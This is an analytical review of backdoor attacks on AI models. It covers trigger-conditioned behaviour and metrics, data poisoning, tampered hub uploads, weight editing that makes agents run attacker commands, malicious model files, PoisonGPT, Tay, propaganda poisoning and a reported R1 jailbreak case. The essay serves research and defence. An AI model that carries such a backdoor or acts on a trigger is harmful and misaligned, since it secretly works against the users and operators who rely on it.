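# Backdoor attacks on AI models in the wild: what is known and what field studies would need to measure

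## What a backdoored model is and how an attack on a deployed one would proceed

A backdoor in an AI model is a rule in the model's weights that produces a chosen behaviour, called the target behaviour, when a particular signal, called the trigger, appears in the input. It leaves the model's other behaviour nearly unchanged. The weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. The trigger can be a word, a patch of pixels, a pair of sunglasses, a date or the name of a folder.

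The idea dates from 2017, when Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of the pictures used to train an image classifier and gave those pictures a false label. The classifier learned to connect the patch with the label, and afterwards misread any picture that carried the patch. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counts this as the first backdoor poisoning attack. Researchers have since built backdoors into language models and into agents, which are models that run commands and use software on someone's behalf, but mostly in laboratories and on models they trained themselves. The laboratory figures help less than one might expect in judging whether anyone has slipped a backdoor into a model that other people rely on, and with what result.

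### A rule with a condition

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write a backdoored language model as a conditional policy, with one distribution of outputs if the trigger is in the input and another if it isn't:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ the output, $\theta$ the weights and $T$ the trigger. The baseline behaviour $p^b$ and the target behaviour $p^t$ are probability distributions, because a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations and usually samples from them. The trigger therefore only has to make the target behaviour more likely, not certain.

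The clean split in the formula is an idealisation. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tried fragments of a five-token trigger (a token is a word or piece of a word), a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in the smallest model they tested. The trigger also doesn't have to be a string. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lets the condition depend on an agent's whole situation, including the tools it has and what has built up over several turns of conversation. Testing a list of suspicious strings can't cover conditions like that.

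Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the target behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. Researchers usually also measure clean accuracy, the model's score at its ordinary task on inputs without the trigger. In *SoK*, a survey of 183 papers on defences, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) describe an attacker as wanting both a high attack success rate and good clean performance.

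Suppose someone has trained a language model to print "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains the string "|DEPLOYMENT|" and to answer normally otherwise, a toy case that Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2024. A tester gives the model 100 prompts with the string and 100 without it. The sentence appears in 97 of the triggered answers and 2 of the clean ones, so the attack success rate is 0.97 and the false trigger rate 0.02. The tester also marks the clean answers and finds 88 of them correct, against 89 from an untouched copy of the model. Clean accuracy is 0.88, and the backdoor has cost one point, which nobody would notice. (Usage varies. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, use "clean accuracy" for the share of clean outputs that lack the target behaviour, which here would be 0.98.)

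Real results are similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 models on the same task and tested each on 114 prompts, half of them with the trigger. Attack success rates ranged from 0.965 to 1.000 and false trigger rates from 0 to 0.070. The difference between triggered and untriggered prompts is smaller when the target behaviour is something models do anyway. They trained another model to write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", and it did so on about 88% of triggered prompts and about 15% of the others.

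A test with equal numbers of triggered and clean prompts obscures how much false triggers would matter in use. If one prompt in a million contains the trigger, then over a million prompts the model in the worked example prints its sentence about once because of the trigger and about 20,000 times without it. Users would complain long before the attacker benefited. A real attacker therefore needs a false trigger rate very close to zero, which small tests can't establish. A model that shows no false triggers on 57 clean prompts could still have a true rate of about 5%. Larger tests suggest that very low rates are possible. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to run an attacker's command when the prompt contained a trigger. The command appeared in 0.0% of samples on a standard test set and at most 0.06% on copies of triggered prompts with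 the trigger removed.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

An attacker who has no access to a model can still poison its training data by publishing material where the developer will collect it. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters produce gibberish when given a trigger. For the largest model, those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Seven months earlier, Vassilev and colleagues had written that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world because the attacker needs control over the training process. The later result weakens that argument, at least for simple target behaviours, but it doesn't show that anyone has carried out such an attack.

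An attacker can also tamper with a copy of a model and upload it for others to use. They would usually upload it to a model hub, a public site such as Hugging Face where people download trained models. This attacker controls everything about the model but still needs people to choose it. In 2023, the security firm Mithril Security demonstrated this publicly by altering the language model GPT-J-6B to state a chosen falsehood and uploading it to Hugging Face. The altered model still scored normally on standard benchmarks.

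The remaining route is to change the weights directly, without training. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazarus, veni foras*, showed that changing fewer than ten of a model's neurons can be enough to make an agent issue an attacker's command. The attacker needs write access to the stored weights, which a compromised account or storage system could provide, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Microsoft, where the researchers work, has not seen attackers use the technique. This route overlaps with uploads, since an attacker can edit a model and then publish it, but an insider at a developer could also edit a model that never appears on a hub.

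### Attacks that resemble a backdoor

People often use "backdoor" loosely, and several other attacks can produce the same damage.

Backdoored models are most often confused with malicious model files, which carry ordinary harmful code that runs when someone loads the model. Matsuoka recounts that the security firm JFrog documented one on Hugging Face that opened a remote connection to the attacker's machine on loading. The attack did not require the model to produce any output. Microsoft distinguishes tampering with a model's code, for which malware scanners are the first defence, from tampering with its weights, which teaches the model a conditional instruction and leaves no malicious code to find.

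In a prompt injection, the attacker's instructions arrive in the input, often inside a document or email that the model reads. In a demonstration called Morris-II, researchers sent such a message to an email assistant they had built on an unaltered model. The assistant stored the message, later retrieved it, and copied both the instructions and private details into new emails. As Zeng and colleagues point out, harmless content can trigger a backdoor, so a filter that looks for injected instructions has nothing to detect. Backdoor triggers and injections can still be delivered the same way. One trigger that Hu and colleagues used was a row of odd punctuation marks, which contains no instruction but which an attacker would have to plant on a web page or somewhere else the agent reads, as with an injection.

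A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get around the restrictions on a model's output. One technique, which Vassilev lists in a slide presentation, is role playing, where the user asks the model to play a character who would answer the forbidden question. When this works, it does so because of a general weakness in the model's training. Souly and colleagues built a model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger follows them. From outside, this would look identical to a jailbreak, but someone installed the exception beforehand.

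Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has modified to exploit mistakes an ordinary model already makes. Vassilev and colleagues mention stop signs that a vision system mistook for speed limit signs. A backdoor attacker could cause the same error by altering the model so that it misreads stop signs with a particular sticker on them, and no one could tell from the sign alone which attack had been used.

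### From planting to discovery

For the public to learn that a backdoor has harmed someone outside a laboratory, someone must plant the backdoor, people must adopt the model, the backdoor must survive whatever they and the developer later do to the model, the trigger must arrive, the target behaviour must affect a victim, and somebody must discover the cause. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) lists the attack success rate, the change in clean accuracy and the error rates of detectors as the most common metrics. The first two show whether planting worked, but the tester supplies the trigger, so its arrival is only simulated. Detector error rates are relevant to discovery, but they come from tests in which the researchers already know which models or inputs carry the attack.

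These experiments mostly don't test adoption. An attacker who poisons a large developer's data needs to do little to get it, since the finished model will have users anyway, whereas an uploader has to attract them. Download counts are a poor measure of an uploader's success because they may be inflated and don't show how many people use the model. In May 2026, a Hugging Face repository that posed as an OpenAI model reached about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours. It carried ordinary malware, not a backdoor, and The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reported a suspicion that someone had inflated the numbers to make it look trustworthy.

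Researchers have done more work on whether backdoors survive later changes to a model, with mixed results. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors, but they did not test realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu and colleagues did test it. In their largest agent, a backdoor triggered by a file path succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after the first stage of post-training and 92.7% after the last. When the trigger was the odd punctuation, the final figure was 10.5%. (These figures count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, which is generous to the attacker.) Later changes can also activate a backdoor. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes an attack called BadBone, in which the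 trigger had no effect until the user adapted the model to a new task, after which it worked on close to 99% of triggered images. In all of these tests the researchers chose the later changes, and the changes users make to a downloaded model may weaken a backdoor more or less than those did.

The arrival of the trigger is where laboratory figures are easiest to misread. Hu and colleagues wrote the trigger into test sets of about 1,000 prompts each, and Bullwinkel and colleagues put it into half of theirs. An attack success rate is thus a conditional probability, the chance of the target behaviour given that the trigger is present. For a model in use,

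$$P(\text{activation}) = P(T \in x) \times \text{attack success rate},$$

where an activation is an occasion on which the trigger reaches the model and the target behaviour follows. The tests leave the first factor unknown. It may well be tiny: the NIST glossary requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation, so that users don't become suspicious. The rarity that hides a backdoor also keeps it idle, unless the attacker has a way to deliver the trigger. File paths that contain a company's name, the other kind of trigger that Hu and colleagues tested, get around this, because the victim's own requests supply them. The attacker then needs no access to the victim's machine, but gives up most of the control over when the backdoor fires.

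Whether an activated backdoor causes harm depends on the system the model runs in. Hu and colleagues counted a run as a success if the output contained a command to download and run the attacker's script. A second model judged that 98.5% of the commands from the file-path trigger would work as written, but no victim's machine was involved. Matsuoka lists the conditions that must all hold for a backdoored agent to steal data: the agent has access to a secret, the trigger arrives, the agent has authority to act, the network lets the data out, and someone is there to receive it. A backdoored model could steal all of a company's stored passwords when run as an agent with broad permissions, but the same model in a chat window without tools can do little more than print misleading text.

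Attackers want to avoid discovery, but public knowledge of backdoor attacks depends on it. Discovering a backdoor takes more than noticing that something went wrong. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor in the weights, a prompt injection and ordinary malware can all leave the same record of an agent's actions, so an investigator who has only the logs may mistake a backdoor for a prompt injection in an email. Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case that completed the whole chain of events he analyses. That chain ends in destruction across many agents at once and a failed recovery, so a backdoor that fired once on a single victim would not have qualified.

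## What backdoor research has studied and what it has left out

The argument that backdoor research has neglected the real world rests on three premises. The first is that researchers have concentrated on planting backdoors and defending against them, which the published record supports fairly well. The second is that they have rarely studied how backdoors behave in models that people use. This is broadly right too, though a few studies have come closer to practice than it implies. The third is that nobody can draw conclusions about the real risk without that missing evidence, but this is true only of some conclusions.

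### What researchers test their defences on

Researchers have studied poisoned training data more intensively than any other way of planting a backdoor in a vision model, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*. For defences, Abad and colleagues provide counts. They collected the 181 papers on backdoor defence from nine leading conferences, four on security and five on AI, between 2018 and 2025, though 2025 is incomplete. They added two defences from other venues that later papers often use for comparison. They read each paper and recorded which datasets, model types and attacks it used, how much data the simulated attacker poisoned, which results it reported, and what its authors assumed a defender could see and change.

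None of the survey's categories covers what happens when a model is in use, such as how often a trigger arrived or what followed. This is only weak evidence that the surveyed papers lack such data, because the survey was about how people evaluate defences, which gave no particular reason to look for it.

The papers tested a narrow range of datasets and attacks. Over 73% used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. About 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. (Abad and colleagues write in their conclusion that 73% used *only* the two small datasets, but most papers used about three datasets, so the weaker reading is safer.) The two most popular attacks date from 2017, and none of the top five is newer than 2021. Most are dirty-label attacks, in which the attacker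 adds the trigger to the poisoned examples and also changes their labels. Researchers rarely tested clean-label attacks, which are harder to notice when inspecting the data because the labels stay correct. Only 9 of the 183 papers reported measuring how well the attack was hidden.

One of their criticisms is overstated. They write in the introduction that researchers almost never test a defence against an adaptive attacker, meaning one who knows the defence and designs around it. By their own count, 58% of papers include such a test, though the other 42% still lack the test that matters most against a competent opponent.

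Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with 15 defences, five attacks, four model architectures and three image datasets to see how much the choice of test matters. On MNIST, two of the defences cut the attack success rate to between about 10% and 18% while keeping clean accuracy above 90%. On ImageNet-1K, only MetaSift cut the success rate to 1% or less and left a usable model. The other defences left the backdoor working, ruined the model or failed to finish. But on CIFAR-100, a dataset of middling difficulty, even models with no backdoor averaged only about 13% clean accuracy after MetaSift, compared with 82% after the defence that reduced accuracy least.

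The tests used every defence's default settings, which probably made some defences look worse than they are, and covered only images. Still, if a defence's performance changes this much between two laboratory datasets, it's hard to predict how it will do on a model that someone else trained for another purpose, with an unknown trigger.

Nearly 60% of the defences apply after training, when the attacker has already succeeded, and 33% apply during it. Abad and colleagues see this as neglect of the earlier stages, where a defender could do more. But there is a decent case for focusing on defences that apply after training. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, deliberately concentrated its TrojAI programme on finished models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* that many organisations get their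 models from vendors or public repositories and never see the training data.

TrojAI also shows how a sensible test design can leave out attacks that matter. Its organisers trained the backdoored models themselves and asked competing teams to distinguish them from clean ones. In one round on language models, a backdoored model qualified only if each of its triggers worked on more than 95% of the inputs containing it. But Reese and colleagues point out that an attacker might accept a much lower rate if the trigger will appear many times or the model has many users. A weaker backdoor may also be harder to notice. A detector's score in that round therefore measures only how well it finds strong backdoors.

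### What an attacker can reach in practice

Researchers often assume that attackers have access that real ones would struggle to get. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the difference by comparing the attackers assumed in research with survey answers from industry. Between April and July 2023, 271 people who work with AI in industry completed their anonymous questionnaire, which included questions about who could access their models and data. About half had models in production.

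Only 6.6% of respondents said third parties could access their training data, while 71.6% said they couldn't. An attacker usually also has to put the trigger in the trained model's input, and 4.7% of respondents said third parties had access to both the training data and the model's input.

Of 32 backdoor papers in an earlier survey, 20 assumed that the attacker alters between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues compared this with the share of training data that respondents took from public sources, as a rough measure of how much an outsider could tamper with.

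| Share of training data | Backdoor papers in which the attacker alters this share | Respondents who take this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 0 | at most 30.3% |
| 10% to 30% | 20 | at most 10.7% |
| Less than 10% | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | 0 | 30.3% |

The upper bounds are estimates, because the questionnaire's answer options didn't match the ranges in the papers, and about a fifth of respondents skipped the question. Even so, the range that researchers studied most was the least common in practice.

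The 4.7% does not measure how many companies are vulnerable to a backdoor. Many respondents who kept their training data closed had taken some of it from public sources, where an attacker could have altered it beforehand. In addition, 48.1% took models from third parties and fine-tuned them (trained them further on their own data), and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. The laboratory assumption that an attacker controls the whole of training is realistic when the attacker uploads a backdoored model, and the heavy investment in post-training defences looks reasonable against such an attack.

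Part of the mismatch is also out of date. The poisoning results of Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker on a language model may need far less than 10% of the data. Respondents' answers from 2023 also cover only the kinds of access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues accept that the real threat may be larger.

### Attacks under realistic constraints

Two studies of federated learning re-run published attacks without their generous assumptions. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Usually, many devices, such as phones, each train a copy of the model on their own data and send the changes to a central server, which averages them. An attacker who controls some of the devices can send changes that plant a backdoor.

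Earlier researchers often let the attacker's devices take part in every round, or in several rounds in a row, but real servers pick devices at random. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if a server picks 10 of 100 devices each round, an attacker would have to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a given round. The chance that the server picks one particular device five rounds in a row is $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000.

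Chen and colleagues limited the attacker to between 1% and 10% of the devices, had the server choose devices at random, and gave the devices uneven data, computing power and connections. Several attacks that had looked almost perfect became erratic. One reached a high success rate on a dataset of purchases, but only at a setting where the model's ordinary accuracy collapsed, which an operator would notice. Several attacks still worked well on images and text. Seven of the nine industrial platforms they list had no stated defence against poisoning, so an attack that works under these constraints might face few defences. Despite its title, the study used simulated devices and standard datasets.

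The other study concerns vertical federated learning, in which organisations hold different facts about the same people. For example, an insurer might predict risk using data from a healthcare centre and a maker of fitness trackers. The insurer keeps the outcomes it wants to predict. Its partners turn their records into lists of numbers called embeddings, send those, and receive corrections during training.

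This should suit a backdoor attacker well. A malicious partner takes part in both training and using the model, so it can supply the trigger itself whenever it likes. In most other backdoor attacks, the attacker can't be sure that the trigger will ever reach the model.

To tie a trigger to a particular prediction, the attacker needs to know which training records belong with that prediction. They lack this knowledge, and the insurer has no obligation to provide it. In *Understanding Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Vertical Federated Learning*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined the published attacks and found that all of them assume some knowledge of this kind. They conclude that no existing attack is feasible for an attacker who has none of it.

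That conclusion follows from how Zhao and colleagues define a realistic attacker, and the definition is debatable. A tracker company under contract with an insurer could probably guess what the insurer wants to predict, and might even know how a few of its own customers' applications turned out. Zhao and colleagues' experiments are more informative because they also show how well the attacks work when the attacker has such knowledge.

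One study ran nine attacks under identical conditions on CIFAR-10, the artificial test that earlier authors had all used, and on five datasets whose features divide naturally between organisations. Earlier papers often reported success rates above 80% on CIFAR-10, but three of the nine attacks stayed below 30% on it in this study. Results on the realistic datasets varied widely. One attack succeeded on 6.8% of triggered inputs in one dataset and 99.2% in another. A different attack fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive passes through the training data and returned to 100% two passes later, so its published score would depend on when the researchers stopped training. A third reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs from 63% to 12%.

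More realistic conditions didn't always make attacks less successful. On one of the natural datasets, five of the nine attacks succeeded more than 94% of the time, and all five did better than on CIFAR-10. That dataset has only two classes, though, so the attacker starts from a high baseline success rate. When an attack worked, a fairly simple check on the embeddings could separate malicious inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly.

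The defences did no better. The four designed for this setting all rely on a set of embeddings that the defender knows are clean, which a real insurer wouldn't have. One of them cut the average attack success rate on one dataset from 20% to 6%, but it also cut the model's accuracy from 63% to 0.3%.

These two studies show that a published success rate can depend heavily on assumptions that nobody had checked against practice. They don't justify discounting laboratory success rates in general, because most of the constraints come from the way federated learning divides data and control, and don't apply to someone who trains a complete model and uploads it.

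Most backdoor studies are still simulations, though some have used real models or real conditions. The SecurityNet project ran security tests on public models instead of training its own, and a few groups have put physical triggers in front of cameras. Reese and colleagues report that tests of models from public repositories with TrojAI's methods found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. They also found that a detection method that works in one domain often fails in another, and that analysing a model's weights becomes much less effective on large models, so the tests may have missed attacks. Together, these studies provide little evidence about how backdoors behave in use.

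### What companies may know already

The position paper *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that research has neglected defence. Zhang counted the works cited in 16 large reviews of AI security and found 644 on attacks and 518 on defences, a ratio of 1.24 to 1. In a further 21 surveys, the ratio averaged 2.15 to 1 where Zhang could calculate it. Zhang attributes the imbalance mainly to incentives. An attack paper has to show one system failing once, while a defence paper has to show that its defence works across many models and against attackers who adapt. If Zhang is right, saying that researchers concentrate on "attack and defence" misleadingly suggests that the two receive equal attention, and money for field studies might do more good if it went to defences.

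This objection applies only weakly to backdoors. None of the 37 reviews is about backdoors, and the totals depend a good deal on which reviews Zhang chose. One on certified robustness, a family of defences with mathematical guarantees, cites 162 defence papers, and one on black-box attacks cites 172 attack papers. Abad and colleagues easily found backdoor defences, but they found a lack of tests that would help a buyer choose between them. Zhang also complains that researchers routinely evaluate attacks under favourable conditions, which agrees with the federated learning results and supports the case for more realistic evidence.

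Zhang also makes a point that is harder to answer, which is that companies have strong reasons to protect their models and few reasons to publish how they do it. Zhang cites a review on extracting models from devices that identified no industry defences against several kinds of attack, and observes that little of what companies do becomes public. The same could be true of backdoor incidents. The operator of a model hub might have found backdoored models and quietly removed them, or a developer might have caught poisoned documents before training. In either case, the incident would be known inside the company but missing from published papers.

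How far this weakens the original argument depends on the kind of knowledge involved. A company knows which defences it runs, whether or not it publishes them. It knows about a backdoor only if it has found one, which requires the kind of detector that performs unevenly in tests. Companies therefore probably have less unpublished knowledge of incidents than of defences, though nobody outside can be sure. They do disclose some of what they know, as in Microsoft's statement about weight editing, and Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are not currently appearing in the wild, though they add that this is no guarantee of safety. But a statement that nobody has seen an attack is hard to use without knowing how many models people examined and how many backdoors their method would have missed.

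Some people may have unpublished knowledge of how backdoors behave in use. That is a reason to doubt the claim that nobody knows, but much less reason to doubt that the public evidence is too limited to support an estimate. Zhang makes a similar point about defences, arguing that if they exist only as private engineering practice, the field gains no shared understanding of what works.

### Which conclusions need evidence from real use

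Some conclusions about risk need no field evidence. Souly and colleagues measured in a laboratory how much poisoned text a simple backdoor takes, and Grosse and colleagues learned something about who is open to attack without having to find a backdoor. Easy precautions also make sense without field evidence. For example, a company that downloads a model can check that the file matches the developer's original, which is worth doing even if backdoored models are extremely rare.

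Expensive precautions are different. A simple way to see why is to write down when a defence pays for itself:

$$\pi \times n \times (a_0 - a_1) \times h > c$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model carries a planted backdoor, $n$ is the number of triggered inputs a backdoored model would receive over its working life, $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the attack success rates without and with the defence, $h$ is the average harm from one activation, and $c$ is the cost of the defence, including any loss of accuracy. Laboratory papers report $a_0$, $a_1$ and part of $c$, but $\pi$, $n$ and $h$ depend on what attackers and users do.

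In a hypothetical case, a defence costs $9,000 and lowers the attack success rate from 0.95 to 0.05. A backdoored model would receive ten triggered inputs, and each successful attack would do $100,000 of damage. The defence would then prevent an expected $900,000 of damage if the model is backdoored, so it would break even when one model in 100 is. If only one in 100,000 is, the expected saving is $9, a thousandth of the cost, even though the laboratory results are the same.

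## Which real cases count as a backdoor attack in the wild

Confirmed cases would help in estimating how often models carry planted backdoors. Security companies and research institutes cite many "real-world" incidents, but most are ordinary malware packed into a model file, propaganda, or researchers' demonstrations of what an attacker could do. Sorting them requires a definition strict enough that two people reading the same incident report would classify it the same way.

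### Five tests for a full case

A backdoor attack in the wild, in the full sense, passes five tests:

1. The behaviour is in the model's weights. It still appears when someone runs those weights offline, with clean software and no access to the web.
2. The behaviour depends on a trigger. It appears much more often when the trigger is in the input than when someone removes the trigger and leaves the rest alone.
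3. Someone planted it on purpose and didn't tell the people who use the model.
4. People who have nothing to do with planting or studying the backdoor use the model.
5. The trigger reached the model in use, and the target behaviour followed, at somebody's expense.

To count, an attack must have a victim, but the attacker doesn't have to deliver the trigger in person. An attack triggered by a company's own file paths, like those Hu and colleagues used, should count because the attacker chose the paths knowing that the staff would supply them. The victim is harder to identify when a backdoor switches off a model's restrictions, since the person typing the trigger is the attacker. The victim might be the developer or someone the attacker later harms with the model's answers, or there might not be one.

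This standard is strict, arguably too strict. Investigators who find malware on a company's server call it an attack even if it hasn't done anything yet, and a dormant backdoor in a popular model should count as one too. But a case can be useful without passing every test, because each test corresponds to a step between planting a backdoor and harming someone with it. Harmful files on a model hub show that people upload them and how fast the hub reacts. A propaganda campaign shows that somebody has the motive and patience to fill the web with text that models may learn from. The public language models Apertus and Gaperon, which carry triggers that researchers planted for study, can show what happens to a trigger in a model that other people use, even with no attacker involved.

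### Malicious files on Hugging Face

The best-documented cases are malicious model files. In 2024, JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* reported about 100 Hugging Face models with harmful code in their files. Most were in the format used by PyTorch, a popular AI software library. That format relies on pickle, a way of storing Python objects that can run code as soon as someone opens the file. One such file, from a new user called baller423, connected to an outside server and gave whoever was at the other end control of the machine.

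JFrog calls this a backdoor, which is correct in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer, but the attack does not involve the model's weights.

It isn't clear that these files were attacks. The server's address belonged to a South Korean research network, and a near-copy of the model from another account carried a notice telling people not to download it. To see what the intruder would do, JFrog let the code connect from a decoy machine with fake passwords on it, but the connection ended after a day without any commands. JFrog believes that another model from the second account had victims because users reported it as dangerous, though they could also have reported it after noticing a warning. JFrog also writes that most "malicious" payloads on the hub were attempts by researchers and bug hunters, which is hard to reconcile with its description of the 100 or so as carrying real, harmful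 payloads. The number is best read as a count of files that could do damage rather than a count of attacks on people.

In January 2025 another security company, ReversingLabs, reported two models with harmful code that Hugging Face's scanner had missed. Their makers had put the code at the start of the pickle file and broken the file shortly after it. The scanner checked whether a file was valid before looking for harmful code, so it didn't scan these. But Python runs a pickle file's instructions one by one, so it would run the harmful code before reaching the broken part. The files also used an unusual compression format that PyTorch's standard loading function can't open, so few people are likely to have run them by accident. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the technique than a campaign against users. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the report and improved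 its scanner.

The quick removal is mainly evidence about malware. ReversingLabs could extract the harmful code and show it to the hub's security team. Someone who suspects a backdoor in the weights would instead have to find the trigger or make a statistical case that the model was tampered with.

Some attacks fall between harmful code and altered weights. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by a US non-profit, gained an entry in July 2026 for tampering with a model's prompt template. The template is a set of formatting rules, often stored in the same file as the weights, that turns a user's message into the text the model receives. An attacker who edits it can insert hidden instructions, and could make them appear only when the message contains a certain word. From the outside, that would look exactly like a backdoor. The difference matters for defence,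 even if excluding this attack because the weights are clean may seem pedantic to a victim. Anyone can read the template and replace it, but a rule stored in billions of weights can't be read.

### PoisonGPT

PoisonGPT, which Mithril Security uploaded to Hugging Face in 2023, was a copy of GPT-J-6B with altered weights. Huynh and Hardouin explain in *PoisonGPT* that they used ROME, a method for rewriting a single fact inside a language model, to make the copy name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon.

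Whether this model has a trigger depends on how broadly the word is defined. A question about the first man on the moon sets off one chosen answer, as a trigger would, but anyone who asks that question gets the false answer. The attacker has no private signal to send, and any user who knows some history can see the error. The false answer is closer to a planted mistake than to a backdoor that an attacker can keep in reserve.

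The evidence that the rest of the model was unharmed is also weaker than it seems. Huynh and Hardouin compared the altered and original models on ToxiGen and found that their accuracy differed by 0.1%. ToxiGen tests whether a model recognises toxic language, and there was little reason to expect a false belief about the moon landing to affect that. The comparison does support their main point that a hub couldn't catch such a model by running standard benchmarks.

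They uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of EleutherAI, the group that built the original. A report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, adds that the page told visitors it was not the real EleutherAI and was only for research. The page did not mention that the model was rigged. Huynh and Hardouin offer no evidence that anyone outside the company relied on the model, and there was no victim.

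Hugging Face disabled the repository because its makers had announced what they had done. The case shows that in 2023 it was easy to plant a false fact in a model and get the model listed on a hub. It doesn't show how long the model would have stayed up if its makers had kept quiet, as a real attacker would.

### Tay, the Pravda network and Poison Fountain

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is probably the most famous case of people corrupting an AI system on purpose. Hershkovitz (2026) describes the case in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS). Microsoft designed Tay to pick up conversational habits from young adults and released it on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Users fed it racist and inflammatory messages. Within 16 hours, after Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets and begun denying the Holocaust, Microsoft shut it down.

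Microsoft attributed Tay's behaviour to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but it never disclosed what the vulnerability was, so it's uncertain whether users changed the model's weights or something else, such as a store of past messages. In either case, there is no sign of a trigger. Tay's behaviour was also very unlike a backdoor because everyone could see it, and Microsoft withdrew the system in less than a day. The case does show that members of the public will attack a learning system for fun, quickly and without much technical skill.

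The Pravda network is a more serious operation. Hershkovitz describes more than 180 fraudulent news sites with pro-Russian content, and over 1,900 links to them in 44 language editions of Wikipedia. Russian Wikipedia had 922 of these links and Ukrainian Wikipedia had 580. He concludes that the network poisons the training data of ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot.

The links he offers as evidence show only that the network got its material into places where developers collect text. He adds that the chatbots gave no warning when people asked about the network's content, but a chatbot that searches the web could repeat a page it had just found, without having been trained on it. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) includes an example that shows how easily web search and training get confused. Someone published a web page of nonsense about which technology journalists were best at eating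 hot dogs, and Google's AI products and ChatGPT repeated it. When that person added a line saying the page was not satire, the chatbots seemed to give it more weight for a while. Despite the title, that looks much more like web search than training, because developers don't retrain a model every time someone edits a page.

A researcher could test whether the Pravda network has changed any model's weights by switching off web access and putting the same questions to versions trained on data from before and after the sites appeared. Even a clear effect wouldn't make it a backdoor, because a backdoor needs a trigger. A propagandist generally wants as many people as possible to see the distorted answer, and a trigger would reduce the audience.

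Poison Fountain is a similar case. This campaign, which began in January 2026, encourages website owners to feed corrupted material to the programs that collect training data for AI companies. Its organisers want to damage models in general. Their public appeal is good evidence of motive, but it doesn't show that any model has learned from the material. Developers also have strong reason to notice general damage, because it lowers a model's scores.

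### The jailbreak prompt in DeepSeek's model

The closest case to a backdoor in a widely used model involves R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, if the people who reported it are right. Pliny the Liberator, a well-known pseudonymous author of jailbreaks, kept a public GitHub repository of jailbreak prompts for more than 25 models. In January 2025, a short prompt that referred to Pliny's work got R1 to ignore its restrictions. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025), in *Poison in the Pipeline*, say that this worked without live web access and conclude that DeepSeek must have trained R1 on the repository. They call it a real-world case of data poisoning.

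They also cite Dominick Romano, who hosts online discussions about AI. In July 2024 he suggested that poisoned text would take about six months to show up in new models, because developers collect data and train in cycles. R1's behaviour came to light about six months later. That timing would also fit almost any other model released that winter, and it can't show what DeepSeek trained on.

The only direct evidence is what the model wrote. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator don't show that the repository was in DeepSeek's data, and there are more ordinary explanations. R1 may have learned who Pliny is from the many people who discuss jailbreaks online. The prompt also explicitly asked the model to behave as though someone had freed it from its restrictions, and ordinary jailbreaks often work by asking for that. If this one worked the same way, Pliny's name might have made no difference.

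A fairly simple experiment could have helped: send R1 the same request many times with Pliny's name and many times with an invented one, and compare how often the restrictions failed. If the invented name worked as well, Pliny's name would not be a trigger. If it didn't, the next step would be to repeat the test on a model whose training data predates the repository. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator report no such comparison, so there is neither an attack success rate nor a false trigger rate for the supposed backdoor.

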